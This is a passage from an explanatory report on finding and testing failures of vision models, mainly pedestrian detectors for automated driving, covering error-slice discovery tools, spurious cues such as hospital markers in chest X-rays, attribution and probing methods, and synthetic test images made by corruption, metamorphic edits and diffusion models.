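The formula also assumes that the tagger and the detector fail independently, and Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true. A dark, blurred, half-hidden pedestrian is hard for both. If CLIP misses the bicycle in the same images where the detector misses the person, the tagged group will look safer than it is, and the formula can't correct the error.

Chen and colleagues are less worried about wrong tags, because a few of them hardly change a group's average. This is true of large groups, but HiBug2 keeps groups as small as ten images, where a single wrongly included miss adds about ten percentage points to the miss rate.

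Gannamaneni and colleagues found large differences between groups of pedestrians in real driving images. For one detector, tested on BDD100K, the corrected error rate was 22% in a slice containing 14% of the pedestrians, compared with about 6% overall. Partial concealment, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the descriptions of the weak slices. The researchers had removed pedestrians who appeared small in the image, because their tags were unreliable and size would otherwise have dominated the results. Many of those pedestrians were far away, and a fast car has to detect people at a distance, so a manufacturer would need to test the detector on them separately.

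### Proposing hypotheses and testing them

Some conditions are hard to express as tags. For example, the tags "bicycle" and "partly hidden" don't specify that a person is standing in front of the bicycle. *SliceLens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses whole phrases, in a method now called GH-ESD. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, uses a short description of the task to list conditions in which a detector might fail. A vision-language model also describes a sample of objects from the data set, and the language model turns features that recur in these descriptions into further hypotheses, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person".

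The program then has to decide which objects fit each phrase. It gives a smaller vision-language model the image, the coordinates of a box and the phrase, and asks for a yes or no. Instead of taking the answer itself, it reads the raw scores *z* that the model assigns to the two words and computes

matching score = e^*z*(yes) / (e^*z*(yes) + e^*z*(no))

If the raw score for "yes" is higher by 2, the matching score is 0.88. Asking the model to state a number directly worked much worse.

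The program then tests for a trend. If a condition causes failures, the model should fail more often on objects that match it more clearly. The program takes all objects above a cut-off score, fits a straight line to their error rate against their matching score, and repeats this for a series of cut-offs. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest upward slope is steep enough. In the experiments, this test improved a combined measure of precision and recall by 3.7% on average over a simple limit on the error rate.

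The test gave no clear trend for "very distant cars", and there were too few examples to judge "cars occluded severely by trees". These outcomes differ for safety work because a lack of examples is a reason to collect more images of cars behind trees, not to drop the hypothesis.

#### The GESD benchmark

To compare methods, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called GESD from about 12,000 public images of everyday scenes, roads and faces. Experts studied the errors that several existing models made on these images and defined 42 slices, half for object detection and half for segmentation (outlining objects pixel by pixel). Annotators spent 1,500 hours checking which objects belonged to each slice. The researchers then replaced the models' predictions for all other objects with the correct answers.

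That last step makes the benchmark cleaner and easier than real test data, because every remaining error belongs to a slice that an expert could describe. Many of a manufacturer's 800 misses would have no common cause.

The main measure, precision at 10, is the fraction of the ten objects a tool ranks highest for a known slice that belong to that slice. On the detection slices, GH-ESD scored 0.73 and the best competitor, HiBug2, scored 0.63. The gap almost disappeared for the top five objects (0.78 against 0.77 for HiBug2 running on the same language model) and widened for the top 20 (0.66 against 0.53).

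A tool can score 1.0 on precision at 10 after finding only ten images from a slice of 500, and the score doesn't fall if the tool also reports many useless slices. Zhang and colleagues measured this second problem separately and found that 74% of GH-ESD's 102 hypotheses matched a known slice, compared with 36% of HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations. An engineer would have to reject about 27 of GH-ESD's hypotheses and more than 2,300 of HiBug2's combinations. This comparison probably favours GH-ESD somewhat, because Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote its hypotheses and judged the matches. Neither measure shows whether a slice is dangerous.

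Most of GH-ESD's success came from the language model's general knowledge. Hypotheses from the task description alone scored 0.62, and those from the data alone scored 0.21. This suggests that the method is better at checking plausible suspicions than at finding unexpected causes of failure, such as reflective strips that make the software miss a person.

### Does a discovered slice help with repair?

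If a slice describes a real weakness, training on more images from it should improve the model. Chen and colleagues used HiBug2's slices to choose 500 extra training images for a detector. Its mean average precision, a standard score that combines precision and recall, rose from 0.651 to 0.683 on separate test images. With 500 randomly chosen images, it reached only 0.655. This is the clearest of the repair results because both methods added the same number of images and the test images were not used to find the slices.

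Yan and colleagues retrained a person detector on images that resembled eight slices that experts had selected. The detector's score rose from 0.754 to about 0.785, while the same amount of extra training on the original data lowered it to 0.727. They measured this on the images in which they had found the slices, so the gain on new images may be smaller.

In the GH-ESD paper, Zhang and colleagues tried to improve a detector that performed poorly on bicycles partly hidden by people. Ordinary further training on bicycle images raised the score for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6 out of 100. A method that gives more weight to groups with high losses, with groups defined by GH-ESD's matching scores, raised it to 33.6. But its learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, was five times as high, and this may explain part of the difference. The score also covers all bicycles,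 so it doesn't show how much detection of the partly hidden ones improved.

### What people conclude from a slice

Before anyone can act on a group of images, a person usually has to decide what the images have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people do this. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of 20 images on which a model often failed to recognise an object, such as a train or a giraffe. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar tool called PlaneSpot, and some were random selections of errors. The students wrote 180 descriptions of where they thought the model did badly. The researchers then looked for other images that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that kind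 of object.

There were enough images to check 136 descriptions. The descriptions were correct 73% of the time for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of a group's 20 images were correct 60% of the time, about the same as for the two tools overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the tools pick out images on which the model fails and leave out similar images on which it succeeds. For example, a tool might show 20 giraffes behind fences that the model missed, which would look like a pattern even if the model recognises most giraffes behind fences.

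People also disagreed about the same images. Three students described each group, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the groups and all different for 30%. If three engineers looked at the five missed pedestrians in the running example, one might write "people with bicycles", another "dusk" and the third "people partly hidden by an object". Each description would lead the company to collect different images, and none establishes why the detector failed.

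The remedy is to test whether a description predicts failures on images that were not used to produce it. Interactive tools make this easier. In a study of VISLIX, six driver-assistance engineers could search for failures by typing a phrase or selecting an area on a map of the errors. One noticed a dense cluster that the program had not reported and found that it contained people with horses. The engineers liked the tool, although two found its explanations superficial. Yan and colleagues did not measure how often the engineers' conclusions were correct.

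Even a correct description may be hard to apply. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), which studied language models rather than vision, found that people have difficulty judging whether a new case fits a description of a known failure. A warning such as "unreliable with partly hidden cyclists" could be similarly hard to apply if test drivers or annotators disagree about what counts as partly hidden.

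### Choosing a method, and what all of them miss

| Method | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | A first look at errors when nobody has a useful list of attributes | Groups may have no clear meaning |
| Tags and search | Checking the conditions in an ODD one by one and in combination | Wrong tags, and thousands of overlapping slices |
| Hypotheses | Conditions that involve relations between objects | Depends on what the language model proposes |

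For the pedestrian detector, a search over ODD attributes is the most useful starting point because an assessor can see which conditions it covered. The search would have to include pairs of conditions to catch failures like the Accord's. Clustering the remaining misses could then show whether the attribute list left something out. For example, if the list omits "pushing a bicycle", the search can't identify that condition, but a cluster of missed people with bicycles might still appear.

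No method can measure a failure in conditions that the test set lacks. The search space in the previous section had 2,400 combinations, so even 20,000 pedestrians would average only about eight per combination, fewer than HiBug2's minimum of ten. Real data are also uneven, with thousands of people walking in daylight and perhaps nobody pushing a bicycle in fog.

HiBug2 can suggest more groups of images to test. It replaces one tag in a known error slice with a similar tag, or has GPT propose difficult combinations of tags. Chen and colleagues report that detection performance was 64.6% below the overall level on slices predicted by replacing tags, and 18.0% below it on slices proposed by GPT. Such predictions are only candidates until someone obtains matching images and runs the detector on them.

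## Finding misleading cues that a model relies on

An error slice shows where the pedestrian detector fails, but not why. The detector in the running example often misses people pushing bicycles at dusk. It may rely on seeing a person's legs, which the bicycle frame hides. If so, people behind low walls are in danger too, and training on more pictures of bicycles may not help them. If the bicycle itself causes the misses, low walls don't pose the same danger.

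Slice discovery can also miss a misleading cue, because the cue may help the detector on the test set. A detector that uses crosswalk stripes to recognise pedestrians will do well as long as nearly all pedestrians in the test images are at crosswalks.

### How a misleading cue gets into a model

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors on the training images. This process does not separate cues that belong to the object from cues that only appear alongside it, so the model may come to rely on either kind. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a label that holds in the training data but may not hold when the model is used.

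Developers usually collect one large set of images and set aside a random part of it for testing. A misleading cue is then as common in the test images as in the training images, so relying on it causes few errors on the test. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians at crosswalks and 40% of those elsewhere. If 95% of the pedestrians in the test set are at crosswalks, the overall miss rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%. On roads where half of the pedestrians cross elsewhere, the miss rate would be 21%.

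A larger test set from the same source would give the same 3.9%. More training data would not necessarily help either, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), which recommends checking the data for such problems before training.

### Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital

The best-documented cases come from medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a model on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The model's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The model reached 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions, but only 0.815 on images from a hospital network in Indiana.

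Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%), so the hospital was a strong predictor of pneumonia. A program that ignored the X-ray and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image had an AUC of 0.861. With only two ranks, the AUC is the average of the share of images with pneumonia that came from Mount Sinai (about 91%) and the share of images without pneumonia that came from NIH (about 80%).

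Within a single hospital, where this trick is useless, the trained model scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Its score of 0.815 in Indiana is in line with these figures, although the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia. The score of 0.931 had overstated how well the model recognised pneumonia, and the model probably didn't get worse when it moved to Indiana.

To check this explanation, Zech and colleagues drew groups of 20,000 patients in which the overall pneumonia rate was always 5% but the split between the hospitals varied. They trained a new model on each group:

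| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | At NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The model with the best internal score has the worst score in Indiana. A manufacturer that used an ordinary test to choose between these models would pick the wrong one.

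One cue that identified the hospital was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Painting over the token would not have solved the problem, because other parts of the image also identified the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained another model to identify the hospital and divided each image into 49 squares. In a sample of 100 NIH images, the model could identify NIH with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 squares, on average. Even within Mount Sinai, a model could distinguish emergency patients from ward patients every time. The two departments used scanners from different makers and had different rates of pneumonia.

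DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied a more extreme case. Several early COVID-19 models had learned from sick patients' images in one collection and healthy patients' images in another, so any difference between the collections separated the two groups perfectly. They rebuilt such a data set from 408 positive images, many of them cropped from scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. They also built a second set from hospitals in one Spanish region, expecting it to contain fewer misleading cues. Models trained on either set had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from that set, but 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other set.

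A test at another hospital can expose a misleading cue, but a good result there doesn't rule one out. DeGrave and colleagues point out that some cues, such as the patient's position or sex, may carry over from one hospital to the next. Similarly, pictures from two cities could both show most pedestrians at crosswalks, so testing in the second city might not reveal that a model relies on the crosswalk to detect pedestrians.

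These models probably did little harm. DeGrave said they were rarely or never used clinically, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the researchers worked. A model can also perform nearly as well on external data as on internal data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reviews six later studies, including one in which a model that distinguishes COVID-19 from influenza on chest scans had an AUC of 0.91 internally and 0.90 externally.

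Engineers can also look for cues in the data before they train a product's model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes models that each respond to one possible cue, such as image sharpness. If such a model can tell positive from negative COVID-19 images, other models could exploit the same cue. The researchers found sharpness and contrast cues in COVIDx, a widely available data set compiled by computer scientists, but not in three sets that medical professionals had curated. The method shows which cues a model could use but not whether it uses them, and it covers only the cues that someone thought to check.

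### Three claims about a cue

Reports of misleading cues often run together three claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | For the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| The cue is present in failures | It is more common among errors than among similar correct results | The frame covers the legs more often in misses than in detections |
| The model responds to the cue | The score changes when only the cue changes | Confidence falls when something covers the same person's legs |
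| The response causes dangerous errors | The change leads to hazardous behaviour | The detector misses the person for so long that the car brakes too late |

A misleading cue can change a model's output without causing an error. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between an X-ray from a COVID-19 patient and one from a healthy patient. In the healthy patient's image, the new marker raised the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. In the COVID-19 patient's image, the swap lowered the estimate from 99.995% to 98.8%, which would not have changed the diagnosis.

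To test whether any clumsy edit would have affected the model as much, the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as a control. In the sick patient's image, none had a larger effect than the marker, and in the healthy patient's image, only four did.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map gives each pixel a number for its contribution to the model's output. DeGrave and colleagues used a method called expected gradients, which compares the image *x* with reference images *x′*. The contribution of pixel *i* is the average of

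(*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × (rate at which the output changes with pixel *i*)

over many reference images and over many blends of each reference image with *x*. A pixel gets a high number if it differs from the reference and the model is sensitive to that difference. The maps often highlighted the lungs, as they should, but also the markers, the corners of the image and the diaphragm, which radiologists don't normally use to diagnose COVID-19.

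A few maps can easily mislead. Janizek, one of the researchers, told the Allen School that a model may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that problems become clear only across many. Zech and colleagues averaged their maps over the 100 NIH images and found that the corners contributed especially strongly to recognising the hospital.

Averaging attribution maps works for X-rays because the body is always in roughly the same place. For pedestrians, an engineer could cut out each person with some surroundings, scale the cut-outs to one size, compute their attribution maps, and average the maps separately for detected and missed pedestrians. If the maps for ordinary pedestrians are brightest in the lower half, the detector may depend on legs, or on shoes, shadows or road markings in the same part of the picture, but the maps don't show which of these it uses.

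### Looking inside the model

Engineers can also examine the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. For example, they can find the images that most strongly activate a particular unit and describe what those images have in common. These descriptions are usually based on correlation, and nobody has checked them against the model's behaviour.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a concept, chosen in advance, from a weighted sum of a model's activations. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to make sets of images that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which way an object faced. They then trained probes on the activations of small vision-language models that could run on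 a car's computer.

The probes could detect whether an object was present from the middle layers of the vision component onwards, but often failed to detect its orientation. They also did worse on more distant objects. In some cases the probe succeeded but the model still answered the question wrongly, so the model contained the information but didn't use it properly.

If a probe can identify a crosswalk from the detector's activations, the detector represents the crosswalk, but its pedestrian score may not depend on it. A probe may also fail to identify legs because the activations encode them in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick up.

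### Captions, amplified correlations and concepts

Other methods start with the failures. Bias-to-Text, from 2024, uses a program to caption the images that a model misclassified, then extracts keywords from the captions. The keywords mean little unless they are compared with captions of correct results. "Street" would be common in the captions of the 800 missed pedestrians, but just as common in those of the detected ones. With perfect captions, a phrase such as "pushing a bicycle at dusk" would fit 5 of the 800 misses (0.6%) and 35 of the 19,200 detections (0.2%), making it rare in both groups but about 3.4 times as common among the misses.

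Captions mention only what a caption writer would notice, and few would note that a frame covers someone's legs. Captions can also mislead. Konforti and colleagues, who developed CB-SLICE, examined a group of women whom a classifier had misclassified. The Bias-to-Text keywords for the group included "native", which the researchers consider an incorrect explanation that could reinforce existing inequalities.

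FACTS, from 2023, amplifies a model's biases before it searches for groups of errors. Suppose a pedestrian detector loses only a little confidence when crosswalk stripes are missing. Few people would drop below its detection threshold, so no clear group of misses would appear. A version that relied heavily on the stripes would miss nearly everyone away from a crosswalk, making the group obvious. Engineers have to confirm each finding on the original model, since the amplified one is not used in the car. FACTS also works on whole images, so to try it on object detectors, Zhang and colleagues had to count an image as a failure if any box in it was wrong. That label doesn't record which person the detector missed.

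CB-SLICE works with concept bottleneck models, which compute the label from named concepts. To measure how much a concept matters, the program sets it first to absent and then to present and records how far the predicted label moves:

influence = (1 − *c*) × *D*(absent) + *c* × *D*(present)

Here *c* is the model's original probability for the concept, and *D* measures the change in the prediction. The program changes only one concept, so it tests whether the label depends on that concept.

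Konforti and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds, a standard set of pictures in which most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water. The model correctly classified about 80% of the land birds on water, even though errors on this dataset are usually explained by the model relying on the background. In one group of errors, a more telling mistake was the model's wrong prediction of "medium size", since about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. An engineer who only counted backgrounds among the errors would have missed the size cue.

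On two versions of the bird model, CB-SLICE had a precision at 10 of 0.78 and 0.83, compared with 0.72 and 0.62 for Domino, the best of the older methods. The tool can also distinguish errors caused by misrecognised concepts from errors caused by rare combinations of concepts. For example, a face classifier failed on blond men without big noses even though it recognised each feature correctly. Only about 1.5% of the men had this combination, compared with 22% of the women, so the remedy would be to add more images of such men.

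The same distinction would be useful for the person with the bicycle, although CB-SLICE doesn't work on ordinary detectors. A detector might misclassify the bicycle's frame as part of a vehicle, or it might correctly detect a torso without visible legs but fail to classify it as a person.

### An agent that tests its own hypotheses

The methods so far produce suspicions that a person then has to test. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, gave the testing to a language model as well. Their agent, SAIA, runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and writes short programs that can query the vision model, fetch its highest-scoring images, and generate or edit pictures. It works in rounds:

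1. SAIA studies images with high scores and lists cues that might explain them.
2. It generates or edits images to test each cue, looks at the scores and revises the list until it reaches a conclusion.
3. A separate copy of the language model writes descriptions of ten images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. All 20 contain the object, but only the first ten contain the cue.
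4. An image generator produces the pictures and the vision model scores them. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, SAIA stops. If not, it studies the exceptions and starts another round.

In one run, SAIA concluded that a model scored teddy bears higher in educational settings. In new pictures, however, the highest scores went to bears that a child was playing with, so SAIA revised its hypothesis. Most runs end after two to four rounds, and a full ten rounds cost about $3.

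#### Planted cues

To test whether SAIA's conclusions are correct, Li and colleagues built 130 models that rely on known cues of 18 types, including colour, material, background, and the age or gender of a person nearby. Each model combines an ordinary object detector with a second classifier that checks for the cue. For example, a bird detector that relies on beaches gives a bird its full score on a beach and a lower score anywhere else.

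On average, SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores better with each round. They also predicted the scores better than descriptions from three simpler methods. One of these was MAIA, an earlier agent that tests hypotheses but doesn't check its final conclusion. MAIA still did worse than SAIA when it was run ten times and its best answer was kept. When GPT-4 compared the descriptions with the true cue, it preferred SAIA's only about 60% of the time for strongly planted cues, where 50% would be a tie. All methods did worse with weaker cues.

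Li and colleagues also built ten models with two cues each:

| Planted rule | SAIA found both cues | MAIA found both cues |
|---|---|---|
| Full score only if both cues are present | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Full score if either cue is present | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

SAIA found neither cue in three of the five "either" models. For a bench detector that favoured wooden benches or beaches, it identified the cue as traditional park benches in natural settings. Li and colleagues suspect that SAIA tends to stop once it has found one cue. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because an engineer might fix the model's reliance on that cue and assume that the problem is gone.

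Real cues are probably harder to find than planted ones, which are clean rules added to a working detector. A cue that a model picks up in training may be faint and mixed up with others. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and an agent built on a current model would probably do better.

The image generator can mislead the agent too. When asked for a person wearing a tie, it nearly always drew a man. SAIA still discovered that a tie detector relied on the wearer being a man, but it needed more rounds because it had few pictures of women to compare. When Li and colleagues replaced half of the images SAIA requested with blanks, SAIA noticed the problem in 80% of the affected trials.

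#### Crosswalks and pedestrians

Li and colleagues then ran SAIA on two widely used models: CLIP and YOLOv8, an object detector that they tested in a version trained for driving. SAIA reported that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and prefers to see bikers from behind or at an angle. The researchers checked the findings on real photographs with and without each cue:

| Model and object | Cue | Average score on generated images, with / without cue | On real images, with / without cue |
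|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |
| YOLOv8, biker | Viewing angle | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |

The drop from 0.49 to 0.07 may partly have other causes, because Li and colleagues selected these photographs instead of editing them. People away from crosswalks may also be further from the camera, in poorer light or partly hidden. The gap is half as large in the generated pictures, which allow more control over the scene. Together, the results make it likely that YOLOv8 responds to crosswalks, but they don't establish how strongly.

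Li and colleagues leave users to judge whether the response is dangerous. At a detection threshold of 0.25, the detector would still find a typical generated pedestrian without a crosswalk but would miss a typical real one. Crosswalks can be a reasonable cue, because people cross there more often and the stripes could help a detector find someone in fog. The danger is in missing people who cross elsewhere, as the woman in Tempe did.

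### Testing the bicycle hypothesis

The test set contains 40 people pushing bicycles at dusk, five of whom the detector missed. Suppose that an engineer looks at the pictures and finds that the frame covers the legs in all five misses. This sounds convincing until the engineer checks the 35 detections and finds covered legs in 25 of them. If the misses had nothing to do with legs, the chance that all five would fall among the 30 people with covered legs is

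30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 × 26/36 = 22%

The pattern is therefore weak evidence even for the modest claim that covered legs are more common among misses.

To find out what the detector responds to, the engineer has to separate the legs from the bicycle:

| | Legs visible | Legs covered |
|---|---|---|
| No bicycle | Ordinary pedestrian | Person behind a low wall |
| Bicycle | Person on the near side of the bicycle | Person on the far side |

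If covered legs cause the problem, confidence should fall for everyone in the right-hand column, including people behind walls. If the bicycle causes it, confidence should fall for everyone in the bottom row. If confidence falls only for people on the far side of a bicycle, neither explanation is enough by itself. The engineer can begin with existing images, but people behind walls differ from other pedestrians in many ways, so editing the same picture to change one thing at a time is a stronger test.

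Suppose the detector has a confidence threshold of 0.5, and covering the legs lowers its confidence by 0.3. In daylight, confidence might fall from 0.9 to 0.6, and the car would still brake. At dusk, it might fall from 0.7 to 0.4, and the detector would miss the person. This would explain why the misses occur at dusk even though the frame covers just as much of the legs at noon.

Even then, a miss in one image need not be dangerous, because the detector can often miss several images and the car can still brake in time. A bicycle frame is mostly open space and the person's legs move behind it, so the detector might find the person in some images and lose them in others, and never make the three detections in a row that trigger braking. The engineer therefore has to test whole sequences of a person walking across the road.

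## Making test images that the data set lacks

Forty people pushing bicycles at dusk are too few to show whether the detector depends on visible legs, and the test set may contain nobody pushing a bicycle in fog. Real pictures of such conditions are scarce. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on a public set of bad-weather driving images that had only 490 images in fog, showing 238 people. Real foggy images also differ from clear ones in light and traffic, and there is usually no clear picture of the same scene for comparison, as *FogDrive* (2026) points out. A higher miss rate in foggy images may therefore have causes other than the fog.

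Engineers can instead alter the images they have. The table lists three procedures, starting with the one that gives the most control:

| Procedure | Input | Expected answer | What keeps the label valid | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed corruption | A real image and a formula for fog, blur or glare | The same boxes | The formula moves nothing in the scene | Almost nothing per image |
| Metamorphic test | A real image and an edit whose effect on the correct answer is known | The same boxes, or boxes that change in a known way | Engineers allow only edits with a known effect | Someone has to write a rule and a tolerance for each kind of edit |
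| Generated scene | A real or simulated image and an instruction in words | The same boxes, if the people and the road stay in place | Masks, automatic filters and human review | Often seconds per image, plus the review |

### Fixed corruptions

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives formulas for glare, fog, motion blur and a partly blocked lens. The formula for fog is

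new pixel = (1 − α) × old pixel + α × 255 × *M*

Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The fog strength α is between 0.4 and 0.8, and *M* is a smooth random pattern of values between 0 and 1 that makes the fog patchy. For motion blur, the program averages each pixel with its neighbours along a horizontal line of 15 to 34 pixels.

This fog is easy to apply but physically wrong, because real fog removes more contrast from distant objects. If a pedestrian's coat is 40 levels darker than the road behind it, an even haze with α at 0.6 reduces the difference to 16 levels at any distance. In the Koschmieder model, a standard description of fog, the share of contrast that remains at distance *d* is e^(−β*d*), where β measures the fog's density. When visibility is 100 m, β is about 0.03 per metre, so 64% of the contrast remains at 15 m but only 30% at 40 m. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*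 (2026) describes a well-known data set that uses this model to add fog to clear street scenes. The method needs the distance to every pixel, but it is better for testing detection at a distance.

The strength of a corruption should also be based on real weather. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for software that counts people in crowds, accepts a level of synthetic rain or snow only if certain appearance statistics fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles for real images. This check doesn't show that a model that works in the synthetic rain will work in real rain. Results on real images are a useful comparison, even when the data set is small. Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on clear daytime images only, and accuracy fell by up to 63% on real images taken at night. The cameras and cities differed too, so darkness may not explain the whole drop.

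A simulator can vary several conditions at once. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 48 km/h. It combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog and two sun angles with four degrees of obstruction, for a total of 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. Five detectors passed if their average confidence reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 m from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road. Fog and low sun impaired detection the most. In clear weather with a parked ambulance partly hiding the sign, the detectors reached 0.75 only at about 13.5 m.

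The rainy scenarios were too lenient because Vassilev and colleagues used the dry stopping distance in every scenario. They calculated that a car on wet asphalt may need about 51 m to stop, so a detector could pass the rainy scenarios and still recognise the sign too late.

### Metamorphic testing

Altered images have no labels, so a test program needs another way to check answers. Metamorphic testing, an older technique from software engineering, checks whether two answers have a known relation to each other. *DeepRoad* (2018) illustrates it with the sine function. A tester may not know the sine of a particular number, but sin(−*x*) must equal −sin(*x*), so a program that breaks this rule has a fault.

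Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, applied the technique to three neural networks that steer a car from camera images. They changed brightness and contrast, shifted, scaled, sheared, rotated and blurred the images, and added fog and rain. The correct steering angle should hardly change under mild alterations, but demanding identical answers would raise many false alarms, since several angles are safe on any stretch of road. They therefore set a tolerance:

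(correct angle − angle for the altered image)² ≤ λ × average squared error on the original images

A small λ causes more false alarms, and a large one hides more errors. The program found thousands of violations, but some alterations change the correct answer. After a rotation of 30 degrees, nobody can say what the angle should be without looking at the picture. Tian and colleagues therefore reported violations only for alterations that left the average error close to its original value. This filter has a serious drawback for safety work, because if dense fog makes a network fail on most images, the average error rises and the filter excludes fog violations from the results.

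A better safeguard is to decide in advance how each edit should affect the detector's output. *TigAug* (2025), which tests traffic-light detectors, requires the same output after a change of weather and a different output after a change in the light's position or state. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) requires a detector to find an inserted object, not to report a deleted one, and to give the same output for everything else. Boxes shift slightly from one run to the next, so requiring exact equality again produces false alarms. For the pedestrian detector, a workable rule is that every person it found in the original image must have a box in the edited image that matches with an intersection over union of at least 0.5.

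A rule that an edit should not change the detector's output tests whether the detector is consistent, not whether it is correct. A detector that misses a person both before and after the edit satisfies the rule, so counting misses still requires the original labels.

### Scenes made by generative models

Diffusion models can make, at least roughly, edits that a formula can't, such as putting a bicycle in someone's hands. Developers train these models to remove noise from images step by step, guided by a text description. To edit a picture, a program adds noise to all or part of it, and the model removes the noise, guided by a new description. Other models can write the editing instructions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), a vision-language model processes a scene and proposes one edit from a fixed list. An image editor makes the edit, and the driving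 software runs again with all other inputs unchanged.

#### Repainting a simulator

*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested four systems that keep a simulated car in its lane. A program changed each camera image from the simulator to show, for example, a desert or a dust storm, then passed it to the steering software. The simulator carried out the steering command on the original road, so its physics stayed the same.

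The researchers compared three ways of repainting road images. Instruction editing changes the whole image to follow a command such as "change season to autumn". Inpainting keeps the road and repaints everything else. Inpainting with refinement does the same, then lightly reworks the whole image so that the road and its surroundings match. In each case the road had to keep its shape, or the correct steering would change. A validator compared the road area before and after, and rejected images with a similarity below 0.9. They also excluded rain and snow, because a slippery road may call for different steering.

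Repainting took 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image and lengthened a 16-minute test to between 53 and 77 minutes. Baresi and colleagues then trained a smaller network for each condition and method to imitate the diffusion model. The smaller networks took 12 milliseconds per image and added only 2% to the test time, but training them took more than 150 hours of GPU time.

With nine conditions, three methods and four steering systems, there were 108 test runs. The cars left the lane or hit something 600 times:

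| Method | Images rejected by the validator | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | About 48% | 411 |
| Inpainting | Less than 1% | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 12% | 92 |

More than two-thirds of the failures came from the method whose images people rated least realistic. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that these images may have misled the steering software, so the 189 failures from the other two methods are better evidence. The researchers report that repainting exposed about 20 times as many failures as the simulator's built-in weather and lighting, which produced 31. They don't say how many runs produced those 31, so the ratio means little.

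The validator accepted a larger share of invalid image pairs than its reported 3% error rate suggests. People agreed on whether the road had stayed the same in 87 pairs, and they judged 23 of these invalid. The validator accepted three of the 23, or 13%. The 3% rate comes from dividing those three by all 87 pairs.

In a more realistic simulator, the researchers tested InterFuser, which drives through city traffic using cameras and lidar. It ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles in repainted scenes, but did neither in the original scenes.

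#### Separating the edit from the generator

Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, measured how much harm the generator does by itself. They tested 13 models that assign every pixel to a class, such as "bus" or "person". Their program edited one attribute of a real image and kept the outlines in place, so the original labels still applied. As a control, it also added noise to each image and removed it again without changing the description. The average scores on one of their two data sets, where 100 is perfect, were:

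| Images | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 84.4 |
| Reconstructed without an edit | 83.2 |
| New colour | 80.5 |
| New weather | 79.6 |
| New style, such as a painting | 76.2 |
| New material | 60.0 |

Yin and colleagues call the generator's effect negligible, which is fair for material, where the score fell by 23 points from the reconstructed images. For weather, however, reconstruction alone accounts for 1.2 of the 4.8 points lost from the original images, or about a quarter.

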